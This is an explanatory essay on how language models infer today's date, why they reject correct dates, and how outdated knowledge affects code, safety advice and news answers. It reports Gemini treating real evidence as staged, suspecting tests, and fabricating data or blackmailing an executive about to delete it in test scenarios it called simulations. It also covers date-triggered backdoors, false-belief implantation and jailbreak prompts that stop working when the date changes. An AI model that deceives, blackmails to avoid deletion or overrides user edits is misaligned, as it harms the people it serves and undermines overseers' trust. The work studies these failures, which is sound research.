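GPT-OSS, GPT-4o mini, Amazon's Nova Lite and OpenChat 3.5 all wrongly gave September or October 2021 as their cutoff. September 2021 was the widely quoted reported cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Later models may be repeating text about GPT-3.5 from their training data. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (Yesilyurt, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team has warned that its models are not reliable about their own cutoffs.

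A model that has to estimate the date should start from the latest events it can recall in some detail, unless its system prompt gives the developer's cutoff date. The cutoff it gives by default could be wrong by years.

### Does later writing make the cutoff seem earlier?

A model that searches its memory carefully may still place its cutoff too early. A plausible reason is that people keep writing about any given month for years. News about August 2025 was available by September 2025, but the court rulings, annual reports, research papers and books about that month came later or have yet to appear. A model whose data ends in September 2025 has therefore learned from only the earliest writing about August. If it looks for where its knowledge becomes sparse, it will choose a month before the true cutoff.

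The size of the error depends on how fast the writing accumulates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the share of all eventual text about a month that exists a months later is

share = 1 − e^(−a/τ)

With τ = 12 months, 22% of the text that will eventually be written about a month exists after three months, 39% after six and 63% after twelve. If a model's estimate of its cutoff is the latest month for which at least half of the eventual text exists, the estimate will be too early by τ × ln 2, or about eight months. With τ = 4 months, the error is just under three months. Nobody seems to have measured this curve for real training data, so both figures are guesses.

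Recent months may be underrepresented in training data. The indirect evidence includes the three-month median in *LLMLagBench*, the finding that models more often switch verb tense before their cutoff than after it, and Anthropic's own dates for some models. Yesilyurt lists a reliable cutoff three months before the end of training data for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and six months before it for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the two dates are the same for the newer Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

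The years mentioned most often in OLMo2's pretraining data are also old: 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. This could be because people kept writing about those years or because old pages are still online. Cheng and colleagues attribute early cutoffs in Wikipedia text to leftover copies, an explanation that doesn't depend on people continuing to write about a month after it ends.

Other evidence goes against a general early bias. The perplexity curves for news turn around near the true cutoff, although a shift of a month or two earlier would be hard to see. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that models knew some recent economic statistics precisely and did worse further back in history. The time it takes for writing about events to accumulate also doesn't easily explain the boundary in February 2023. If that were the cause, knowledge should fade at a similar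 distance before each model's cutoff, but models with cutoffs from 2023 to 2025 share the same boundary.

An early bias of a few months is therefore likely for many models, but its cause remains unproven. A direct test would be to count how often web pages mention a month such as March 2015 in each yearly crawl from 2015 to 2024. Yan and colleagues sorted their training data by crawl year, so the data for this count exist. Until someone does it, a correction of three months, with a range of zero to six, is reasonable for a cutoff that the model infers from its own knowledge, while a cutoff that the developer reports needs no correction.

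### Adding the time since the cutoff

The estimate of today's date has four terms:

today ≈ perceived cutoff + correction for the early bias + time from cutoff to release + time in service so far

The time from cutoff to release varies a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for a model that began to reach customers on September 3. According to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026 and came out in July. The table adds figures from Anthropic and from Yesilyurt, who compiled his from developers' documentation. Where only the month of a cutoff is public, the count starts at the end of that month.

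| Model | Reported cutoff | Release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | December 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | April 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 5 |
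| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | November 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | May 2026 | 16 |

Yesilyurt's list contains at least one doubtful entry. It gives January 17, 2026 as the release date of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* gives February 17, so the table leaves that model out.

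The median interval is five months, though these eleven models are not a random sample. Intervals can be long because developers release several models with the same cutoff. GPT-5.1 has the same cutoff as GPT-5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash has the same cutoff as the other Gemini 3 models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reported in 2025 that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. If this trend continues, a model will tend to overestimate its own interval, because it can learn typical intervals only from its predecessors.

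If people use a model equally often for L months, the average conversation takes place L/2 months after release. If use instead declines steadily to zero over those L months, as customers move to newer models, the average is L/3. For a model used for one year, these averages are six months and four months.

Some models stay in service for about a year, such as Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic retired exactly a year after its release. Others last longer. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about 21 months, and *OpenAI models*, an independent list, shows GPT-5 as deprecated (due for retirement) more than a year after its release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days, according to *Anthropic models*.

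### A worked example

The following example is illustrative and does not describe a particular model. Suppose a model's detailed memories end around September 2025:

September 2025 + 3 months + 5 months + 6 months = November 2026

The first three months correct for the early bias and put the true cutoff in December 2025. Five more months put the release in May 2026. The last six are half of a one-year service life. The next table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at their best guesses.

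| Term | Best guess | Low value → estimate | High value → estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cutoff | September 2025 | June 2025 → August 2026 | December 2025 → February 2027 |
| Correction for early bias | 3 months | 0 → August 2026 | 6 → February 2027 |
| Cutoff to release | 5 months | 2 → August 2026 | 16 → October 2027 |
| Time in service | 6 months | 0 → May 2026 | 12 → May 2027 |

It is unlikely that every term is at its extreme at once, so adding up all the low values or all the high values gives too wide a range. If the errors are independent, their variances add. A standard deviation of two months for the corrected cutoff and four for the release interval is a rough judgment from the evidence above. Time in service, if spread evenly over a year, has a standard deviation of 12/√12, or about 3.5 months. The total is then

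√(2² + 4² + 3.5²) ≈ 5.7 months

If the date is normally distributed around mid-November 2026, there is about a two-thirds chance that it falls between May 2026 and May 2027, and a 90% chance that it falls between February 2026 and August 2027. The probability is about 57% for 2026, 39% for 2027 and 3% for 2025. A model that assumes it is still the year in which its knowledge ends would answer 2025, which is almost certainly wrong on these assumptions. The true distribution probably has a longer tail towards late dates, because some models are released more than a year after their knowledge ends or stay in use for two years.

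No study seems to have tested this estimate on a range of models, but reported cutoffs allow a rough check. They need no correction for early bias, so the estimate is the cutoff plus eleven months. The table compares this estimate with treating the cutoff as the present, for a model in use in October 2026.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Estimate | Error of the estimate | Error if the cutoff is "now" |
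|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | May 2027 | 7 months late | 4 months early |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | March 2027 | 5 months late | 6 months early |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | December 2026 | 2 months late | 9 months early |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | December 2025 | 10 months early | 21 months early |
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | July 2024 | 27 months early | 38 months early |

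The estimate is closer for four of the five models. It is worse for Fable 5.1, which had been out for only a month. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the estimate falls five months before the model's release, because the real interval was much longer than usual.

### Why the estimate fails after years in storage

The estimate assumes that the model is being used at a typical time after its release, which stops being true when a model outlasts an ordinary service life, as Opus 3 did. Nothing in the weights indicates when this has happened. A model restored after ten years on a disk would still estimate November 2026, just as it did in its first week. It would also give the same narrow range, because the uncertainty in the calculation covers only variation between models in normal service.

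Evidence from after the cutoff has to come through the context. An agent that can call a clock should do so, and it then needs no estimate. Without a clock, it can look for the latest credible date in its files, messages and tool results. If a log records that a backup finished on March 3, 2031, then today is March 3, 2031 or later:

today ≥ latest credible date of something that has already happened

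A date is credible evidence about the present only if it belongs to a completed event. A contract that expires in 2035 could have been signed in 2026, and a novel or a test file can contain any date. A computer with a wrong clock can also put a future date on a file.

Even a genuine date in a record gives only a lower bound on today's date, because the model may read the record years after it was last updated. For example, a folder that someone archived in 2031 and opens in 2036 contains nothing from the five years in between. Similarly, the last entry in an agent's own transcript shows when the agent stopped, not when it resumed.

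The effect of a lower bound on the estimate depends on where it falls in the distribution. In the worked example, a log entry from January 1, 2027 rules out all earlier dates, which held about 60% of the probability. If the model rescales the remainder, the average moves from mid-November 2026 to around the start of May 2027. The best guess is four months later than the log entry because there is no particular reason to think the entry is from today.

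This calculation is unsuitable for the entry from 2031. A normal distribution centred on 2026 has almost no probability beyond March 3, 2031, and what remains is concentrated just after that date. The formula would therefore place today within days or weeks of the entry, with great confidence. But an entry that far beyond the expected range is evidence that the model is no longer in ordinary service, so the old distribution does not apply. The entry still shows that it is at least March 2031, and how much later it might be depends on how old such records usually are when someone opens them.

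### Refusing to guess, or giving a best guess

A model without a clock can also refuse to name a date. Refusing is honest, and it is the right response to many questions about events after the cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues asked PLLuM, a version of Mistral Small with further training, 252 questions about events after its cutoff. It tended to answer instead of refusing and got full marks on only 20, some of them because the scoring was lenient. The original Mistral Small refused nearly all questions about 2025, and the 15 answers it attempted were all wrong.

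The current year is much easier to guess than the name of a person in the news, because only a few years are plausible and a wrong guess is likely to be off by just one. Some questions also can't be answered without a date, such as how old a person born in 1990 is, or whether a five-year warranty from 2022 is still valid. A model that refuses to estimate the year either gives no help with these questions or silently assumes a year anyway.

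If a model gives a guessed date without saying it is a guess, the reader cannot tell it from a date the model read off a clock. The forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* quotes OpenAI's explanation that standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, a model can only gain by guessing, however unsure it is.

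Suppose instead that a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, while refusing is worth 0. Guessing then pays when

p > c / (1 + c)

where p is the probability of being right. With p = 0.57, as for 2026 in the worked example, guessing pays as long as a mistake costs less than about 1.3 times what a correct answer gains. That covers casual questions. It doesn't cover filing a legal document or deleting supposedly expired records, where the model should get the date from a person or a clock before it acts.

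In the worked example, a useful answer would be that the model has no clock to check, but that it is probably late 2026 and could be anywhere from early 2026 to mid-2027. If the user insists on a single year, the answer is 2026. When the model has to act on the estimate, it is sometimes better to assume a date earlier or later than the best guess. For example, it makes sense to assume a late date and search when checking whether a software library has a newer release, but it is safer to assume an early date and keep waiting when deciding whether a waiting period has ended.

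## When a model is told the date and does not believe it

A model may reject the correct date even when it is told it. Several versions of Google's Gemini have responded to the correct date, or to real news from after their training cutoff, by calling it a mistake, a trick or fiction. This section calls such text "disbelief", whether it appears in a model's reply or in the reasoning written before it, without assuming anything about what happens inside the model.

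### Three reports about Gemini 3

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got access to Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, one day before its release. According to BusinessGhana, a news site, when he told the model the date, it accused him of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results. It replied that they were AI-generated fakes and listed the details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found the same headlines and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong."

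Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt. If so, the prompt may have contained the wrong date, and the model normally gives the system prompt more weight than the user's messages, which would make its resistance less strange. An outdated prompt can't explain the next two reports, because the prompts in those cases contained the right date.

Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. In the LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, she reports that the system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, but the model's reasoning placed the real world in 2023 or 2024. It decided to treat her nonfiction as "a purely fictional scenario" and doubted that GPT-5, released three months earlier, existed. It gave no hint of this in its edits. During a casual coding task, she also asked the model to estimate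 the probability that it was in an evaluation, and its answers ranged from 10% to 65%.

Jeff Kaufman still saw the behaviour three months later. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), he describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but in its reasoning it treated search results dated 2026 as "alternate reality or satire". When he asked about a broadcast by the vice president, its reasoning described the results as "almost certainly simulated". It also treated the date in the prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence that this was a test. Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time and tokens on a complicated hypothetical.

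The model called Donald Trump's election victory counterfactual, among other things. Trump won in November 2024, two months before the January 2025 cutoff that Google reports for the Gemini 3 models. The model's effective cutoff for US politics therefore seems to be earlier than the reported one, which makes the gap between its knowledge and the current date even longer.

These reports show that the behaviour exists and that odd reasoning can precede a normal answer. We can't judge from them how common the behaviour is, because people post strange outputs and ignore ordinary ones. Kaufman's question about the Department of War is a partial exception. It was the first query he thought of trying, so the behaviour was probably not rare in his use. The visible reasoning may also be a summary, and may not be what produced the answer.

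*Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, an older complaint on Google's developer forum, shows a different fault. It quotes the model's comments on a long document. The model gives the current date as April 3, 2025, then objects that the document treats fires in January 2025 as a past event. It had accepted the date but did not use it when judging whether the fires were in the past. This is closer to the finding that a date in the prompt can change the year a model states without changing its verb tenses.

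### Tests on Gemini and other models

In the fourth of a series of informal research updates, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team tested for what it calls date confusion. The team used 800 prompts that ask a model to summarise documents dated 2026. A language model then judged whether each response, including its reasoning, expressed doubt that the year was 2026. The test measures only this doubt, so a response can count as confused even if the summary is perfect.

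The team describes date confusion as a trait that Gemini has and other models lack. Its comparison models included OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the Gemini models with the trait, came out as a preview on February 19, 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, according to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026). That was a week after Kaufman's post, and the gap between the model's cutoff and its release was already more than a year. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed in May with the same cutoff, but DeepMind's test did not include it. The difference between Google's models and other developers' may also be smaller than the team's description suggests. One reader of the update ran a quick test on smaller open models and found that Google's Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B.

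Disbelief can also take the form of a refusal. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the system prompts of six open models with 3 to 24 billion weights, then tested them on questions unrelated to the date. They searched about 3.7 million possible dates for the ones that disrupted each model most. On general-knowledge questions, a date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 36.5 percentage points. Its responses were often refusals that questioned the date and cited its December 2023 cutoff. For Llama 3.2 3B, refusals made up 61% of the answers that went from right to wrong at the most disruptive dates on two of the benchmarks.

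Both Llama models receive a line with their cutoff directly above the date, so the contradiction is easy to see. But the other four models also receive a cutoff line, and refusals did not lower their accuracy.

For gaps of ordinary length, no scored date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model. Between two such dates, a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong, but the changes mostly cancelled out. Moving the date by one day had about the same effect as changing how many questions the computer processes at once, so most of these switches probably have nothing to do with whether the model believes the date.

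The size of the gap also did not reliably predict how much a date would hurt performance. When the researchers fixed the day at July 14 and tried years from 1 to 9999, no year lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 5.2 points on the two benchmarks where the worst dates had lowered it by 28.1 and 36.5. A model restored from storage in 2036 would therefore not necessarily stop working when it reads the date, but it might become more cautious. Llama 3.1 8B refused 9% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, and some dates in the distant past or future raised that share to between 24% and 31%. All six models tested are small by the standards of 2026, and none is a Gemini model.

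### Why would a model reject a correct date?

People have proposed at least four explanations for Gemini's behaviour:

- Its training included tasks set in invented futures.
- It went through too much reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.
- Training against manipulation made it suspicious of what prompts claim.
- It has a very strong prior, meaning a strong expectation before it sees any evidence, that the present is a year from its training data.

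Google DeepMind's experiments are relevant to all four. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, using the same prompts in every run but taking the responses from different models. The fine-tuned model doubted the date when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did not when trained on OLMo's original responses, which came from two other open models, or on responses from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

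Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and so with the same expectation about the year. A strong prior from pretraining is therefore not enough to cause the behaviour, though it may contribute. Fine-tuning can also supply a prior, as it did in the OLMo2 models that named whatever year their fine-tuning data mentioned most.

The next experiment suggests that dates in the fine-tuning data contribute to the doubt. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's response or the one in OLMo's data mentioned a date. When the team used Gemini's responses for only these prompts and OLMo's for the rest, the model doubted the date. When it did the reverse, the doubt disappeared. Yet when the team deleted the 734 prompts and used Gemini's responses for the rest, the model doubted the date almost as much as it did with all of Gemini's responses. Something in Gemini's other responses must also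 cause the doubt, and the team doesn't know what. Filtering out the obvious examples doesn't work, so developers who want to remove the doubt should replace the responses with better ones.

The explanation based on invented futures has little direct evidence. No public account of Gemini's training seems to confirm that it included such tasks. The team swapped the responses to 2,327 prompts where a response mentioned possibly being in a simulation, and to 540 where a response involved role-play. Neither swap changed date confusion more than expected from the number of prompts. But these were OLMo's prompts, and Google's may contain a different kind of fiction.

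Blair suspects that the doubt comes from reinforcement learning on too many tests, which could teach a model to expect a test everywhere. But Gemini 3 Flash already doubts the date after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. In the third update of the same series, Google DeepMind compared versions of Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro from this stage with the finished models. The two stages scored very similarly on most safety-related measures, including how often the models noticed that they were in a test. Reinforcement learning could still be the original source if an earlier model acquired the habit that way and then wrote the fine-tuning responses for later models.

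Training against manipulation is a plausible explanation because developers want models to resist instructions planted in web pages and users who lie about the situation. A model that learns this too broadly might reject honest evidence. The explanation fits Karpathy's conversation, where the evidence came from a user, better than Kaufman's, where it came from a search tool and the system prompt. Swapping the responses to 210 prompts that either model had refused had no special effect on date confusion. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since refusing a harmful request is different from suspecting a lie.

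Of the four explanations, a prior that comes at least partly from fine-tuning fits the experiments best. The evidence covers only a few models, and the only team to publish such experiments works for the company that makes those models.

### How much evidence should it take?

Suppose that a model's memories end in 2024 and that it has to choose between two accounts of its situation. Either time has passed and it is now 2026, or it is still 2024 and somebody has staged whatever suggests otherwise. Bayes' rule gives the odds that time has passed after the model sees some evidence:

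odds after = odds before × p(evidence | time has passed) / p(evidence | staged)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 90% chance of seeing a system prompt dated February 2026 if time has passed, but only a 10% chance if it is still 2024, because few people write future dates into prompts. Seeing the date then multiplies the odds that time has passed by nine. A model that initially gave this a 1% chance would move from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 9 to 99, or about 8%.

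Search results from news sites, timestamps on a user's files and the release date of an installed program could each multiply the odds by nine again, if they are equally informative and independent of one another. The table shows how the probability that time has passed changes as each source is added, for three priors.

| Prior | One source | Two sources | Three sources | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
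| 50% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% | 98.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0009% | 0.008% | 0.07% | 0.7% |

Four sources are enough to convince a model that initially assigns a 1% probability to the scene being real. A model that starts at one in a million would still assign more than 99% probability to the scene being staged, and it would need seven sources to reach an 83% probability that the scene is real. If the initial probability were exactly zero, no amount of evidence would change it.

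The independence of sources matters as much as their number. At first, all the evidence came through Karpathy. Someone who forges one article will probably forge the next, so the second and third articles add little. A model with a 1% prior could reasonably stay near 8%. The search tool made a difference because Karpathy did not control what it returned.

A model can also fail to update because it assumes that a staged scene would contain all the same evidence. If it thinks the date line is 90% likely to appear whether the scene is real or staged, seeing the line doesn't change the odds. In the excerpt about the vice president, Gemini went further and counted the date as evidence of a test. That would be right only if correct-looking dates were more common in tests than in real use, but a product that supplies the date does so in every ordinary conversation.

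Another mistake is to reject news because it is surprising. Every year's news is improbable in its details. Suppose a set of headlines had a one-in-a-million chance of coming true and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of appearing in a future someone invented. The headlines are very surprising either way, but they are still 100 times more likely if time has passed than if someone made them up.

A model that suspects it is being tested is right that the system prompt, search results and files might not be independent sources, since a test designer could control all of them. But a test of a finished model also takes place after its training data ends, so even if the scene is staged, the model has no reason to conclude that it is still 2024. It should expect to be out of date whether or not it is being tested, and a prior of 1% for time having passed is a mistake even before it sees any evidence.

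### When a model treats real consequences as unreal

In Kaufman's case, the model's disbelief wasted some computation. An agent that changes files or sends messages can do more harm. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another post on Google's developer forum, describes a Gemini agent that was converting a website in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The agent offered to add links supporting some statements about a war, and every link it added led to a missing page. It then explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future. Disbelief may not have been the cause, because models also invent links for other reasons and the agent gave this explanation only afterwards.

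The first of Google DeepMind's updates examines how Gemini acts when it believes a situation is not what it appears to be. The team used three sets of public test scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by unethical means. In one scenario, an agent has to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit and can make up the missing data. In another, an agent can blackmail an executive who is about to delete it. A language model read Gemini's reasoning and identified the cases where Gemini clearly regarded the scenario as simulated or fictional.

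In those cases, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall, but that average combines two opposite patterns. Gemini behaved better than usual when its reasoning described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and worse when it described a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In one case, it considered that it could "invent plausible dates since this is a simulation".

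The team acknowledges that this is a correlation. The talk of a simulation could be an excuse for a shortcut the model would have taken anyway. The team doubts this, because most such tests score what a model does, so an excuse in its private reasoning gains it nothing. But a model rewarded in training for finishing tasks by any means could have learned the shortcut and the excuse together.

No published experiment seems to test whether doubt about the date leads to worse actions. Date confusion and blackmail were partly independent in Google DeepMind's fine-tuning runs, where Gemini's date confusion depended on responses that mention dates and its blackmail depended on responses that involve role-play. A model may therefore doubt the date and still act responsibly. But a resumed agent's ordinary surroundings can look staged, because after a long gap it will read about officials, products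 and prices that it has never encountered. If it mistakes a real payment system for part of a puzzle, it may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Suspicion also makes test results harder to interpret. Evaluators often worry that a model behaves better when it notices a test, and DeepMind cites evidence of this for Claude Opus. Gemini's results show that a model can also behave worse. A high rate of misconduct in an artificial scenario could therefore overstate or understate the rate in real use. If the scenario contains documents from 2026 and the model keeps treating the year as 2024, the date alone could make it suspicious.

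The date can affect a safety result even when the model shows no suspicion. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 prompts that had got past Llama 3.2 3B's safeguards on one date, then reran them with other dates from 2024 to 2026. Between 15% and 32% of the prompts no longer worked, depending on the date. None of the eleven common evaluation programs they checked fixes the date by default, so two teams could run the same test on different days and get different results without knowing why.

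### Accepting a false date

Training a model to accept any date it receives could stop it from rejecting correct dates, but the model would then accept wrong ones too. A resumed session may still contain its start date, and a computer that has lost its clock settings may report January 1, 1970.

A model can rule out some dates on its own, because its training data contains documents from later years. But when Zahran and colleagues dated the system prompt 1970 or 2000, the six models' accuracy changed no more than it did with random recent dates. Carrying on as normal is the right response to a maths problem, but not for an agent that has to decide whether a security certificate has expired.

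People can also supply a false date deliberately. Someone who wants a confidential report early could tell an agent that the embargo ended last month, or set the clock back so an expired permission looks valid. Zahran and colleagues point out that a person who controls the clock usually already has wider access. But anyone who can write to the agent can state a date in a message. Researchers have also trained models to switch to hidden behaviour when the prompt suggests a particular date, which gives an attacker another reason to lie about the date.

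Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested how far a prompt can make a model believe something false, mainly using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They put a false fact in the system prompt and counted how often the model acted on it without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate was 9%. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from.

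They then fine-tuned the model on documents about ten thousand other false facts, with a prompt before each document that stated its fact. The rate rose to 86% on facts that the model had not seen in training. In one example, the fine-tuned model invented supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated. This would be dangerous in a resumed system because much of its knowledge really is outdated, so a false claim with a recent date can easily pass for news.

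Sutradhar and Roger have a legitimate purpose, since a model that believes it is in a real situation would be easier to test. Even their fine-tuned models were less likely to adopt facts dated after the knowledge cutoff as their own, and tended to attribute them to the prompt instead. Attributing a date to the prompt is better than adopting it, because a model that writes "according to the system prompt, today is October 7, 2026" can still act on the date, and anyone who knows the date is wrong can see where the mistake came from.

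How much confirmation a date needs depends on how it compares with the model's own estimate. A date before the knowledge cutoff is wrong, whatever its source. A model in service should expect a date from a few months to about two years after the cutoff, so a line in the system prompt is normally enough. A date ten years after the cutoff is possible for a model restored from storage, but a faulty clock or a lie could also explain it, so the model should look for a second source that the author of the first could not have written.

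## What goes wrong when a model acts on outdated facts, and what dates, search and retraining repair

A model can accept today's date and still act on a fact that stopped being true months earlier. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer to a question whose answer has changed since training. In stale recall, the model gives an answer that was correct in its training data, such as the name of a previous officeholder. In confabulation, it gives one that was never correct. Stale recall is harder to notice because many old documents support it.

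### Code for the wrong version

Most programs depend on libraries, packages of ready-made code that other people maintain. Maintainers rename functions, change their parameters and remove old ones. SciPy, a scientific library for Python, removed its histogram function and directed users to the one in NumPy, another library. The code used to train a model accumulates over years, so it mixes many versions of each library.

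*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with about 125,000 questions on three Python libraries in 29 versions. The models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, or list a function's parameters. The paper compares stable functions, which stayed the same in every version covered, with evolving ones, which maintainers added, removed or changed. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the two best models from OpenAI and the best model from each of Anthropic, Google and Alibaba.

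| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The difference is small for old releases and grows for newer ones. Versions released after training ended can't fully explain the decline, because the researchers found that closeness to a model's cutoff did not account for it.

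When models had to choose a function, they fell back on familiar ones that exist in most versions and rarely named one that belonged to a different version. They mixed up versions more visibly when they had to list all of a function's parameters, and generally 6% to 14% of those answers were right for some other version. Cipollone and colleagues argue that code built from familiar functions usually runs and passes automatic checks, so an agent gets no error that would prompt it to check the documentation. They did not test any agents, and their models had no tools and, in the main runs, no time to reason. Reasoning raised the scores of the three models they retested, but the gap in scores between stable and evolving functions still widened with each release.

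Some calls to outdated functions keep working for a while. A function is deprecated when its maintainers still ship it but advise against using it, often because they plan to remove it. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), the baseline model solved 30.49% of tasks if deprecated functions counted as correct and 21.95% if they did not, so more than a quarter of its working solutions relied on them. One method in the study raised the first figure to 74.39%, but 29.27 points of that total came from solutions that used deprecated functions. A test that checks only whether code runs today would show a large improvement without identifying the code that may break at the next upgrade.

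A model may also have to choose which version of a library to install. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and asked them to state a version for each library they used. The models favoured a narrow range of popular releases that lagged their own cutoffs by 9 to 31 months. This lag comes on top of the gap:

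age of the chosen version = gap + lag behind the cutoff

A model used six months after its cutoff would therefore choose versions that are about 15 to 37 months old. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks with stated versions included at least one version with a publicly known security flaw. In one example, a model chose version 41.0.3 of the cryptography library, which installs without warning and has seven known vulnerabilities. In 72% to 91% of cases, the flaw was public before the model's cutoff, so the version was already a bad choice at that time.

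The newest version of a library isn't always the right one either, because many projects stay on an old release for years when upgrading takes a lot of work, and new code has to work with that release. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark that runs each model's code under both an old and a new version of a library. An agent that learns it is two years out of date and updates every call to the newest version could break a project that still uses the old one.

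A model that is wrong about the year can also mistake correct data for an error. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, a user called raoul describes showing a Google model a picture of a log dated 2026. According to the user, the model assumed it was still about 2024, tried to fix the date as a bug, and then would not accept the changes the user had asked for. This is only one forum complaint, but it shows how the disbelief described earlier can lead to an edit. A similar "fix" in a working program might make it reject or alter valid dates.

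### Advice under superseded rules

An answer based on an outdated safety limit produces no error message, unlike code that crashes because it calls an old function. While testing models for *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers called for intervention. The model answered from US workplace standards with higher thresholds and expressed no doubt that they were current. According to the researchers, those standards were outdated, and the EU had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, two months after the model's reported cutoff.

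The question contained no date and no mention of a new law, so little in it indicated that the model's figures might be old. An employer who followed the answer could leave a worker exposed at a level that European rules no longer allow. This is a single exchange with a model from 2024, and the answer also relied on a US standard, which would be wrong for a European factory even if it were current.

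*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, summarises a test of eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on medical questions where new research had changed the verdict. The models did much worse when the correct answer was the up-to-date one, and often gave the older verdict. The suggested explanation is that older literature dominates the training data. If so, a model may give the older verdict even when its training data includes the newer finding, and a recent cutoff offers only partial protection.

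A model that always gives the latest version of a statute can also get legal questions wrong, because a dispute over a contract from 2019 may depend on the law as it stood in 2019. *Asking For An Old Friend* cites earlier work in which models sometimes did better on older material and sometimes favoured recent information too much.

### News from after the cutoff

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, WIRED asked several chatbots about it, including the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results. ChatGPT, whose model had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the question's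 premise.

Claude at first made the same mistake, according to WIRED's article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, answering that these events had not happened as of its January 2025 cutoff. It then searched for recent developments, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Google's chatbot also got the story right.

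ChatGPT wrongly treated its lack of any memory of the raid as evidence that the raid had not happened. A model with a cutoff of September 2024 would have no memory of a raid in January 2026 whether or not it took place, so ChatGPT should have searched or answered that it could not tell. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article from a journalism research centre at Columbia University, warns that such confident denials may also lead people who have read a true report to believe that somebody has manipulated them.

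### Why confidence does not fall with accuracy

If a model gives a chief executive's name a probability of 90% in January and the company replaces her in February, the model will still give 90% in March, because its weights haven't changed. A later date in the prompt lowers the probability only if the model has learned that answers of this kind go out of date.

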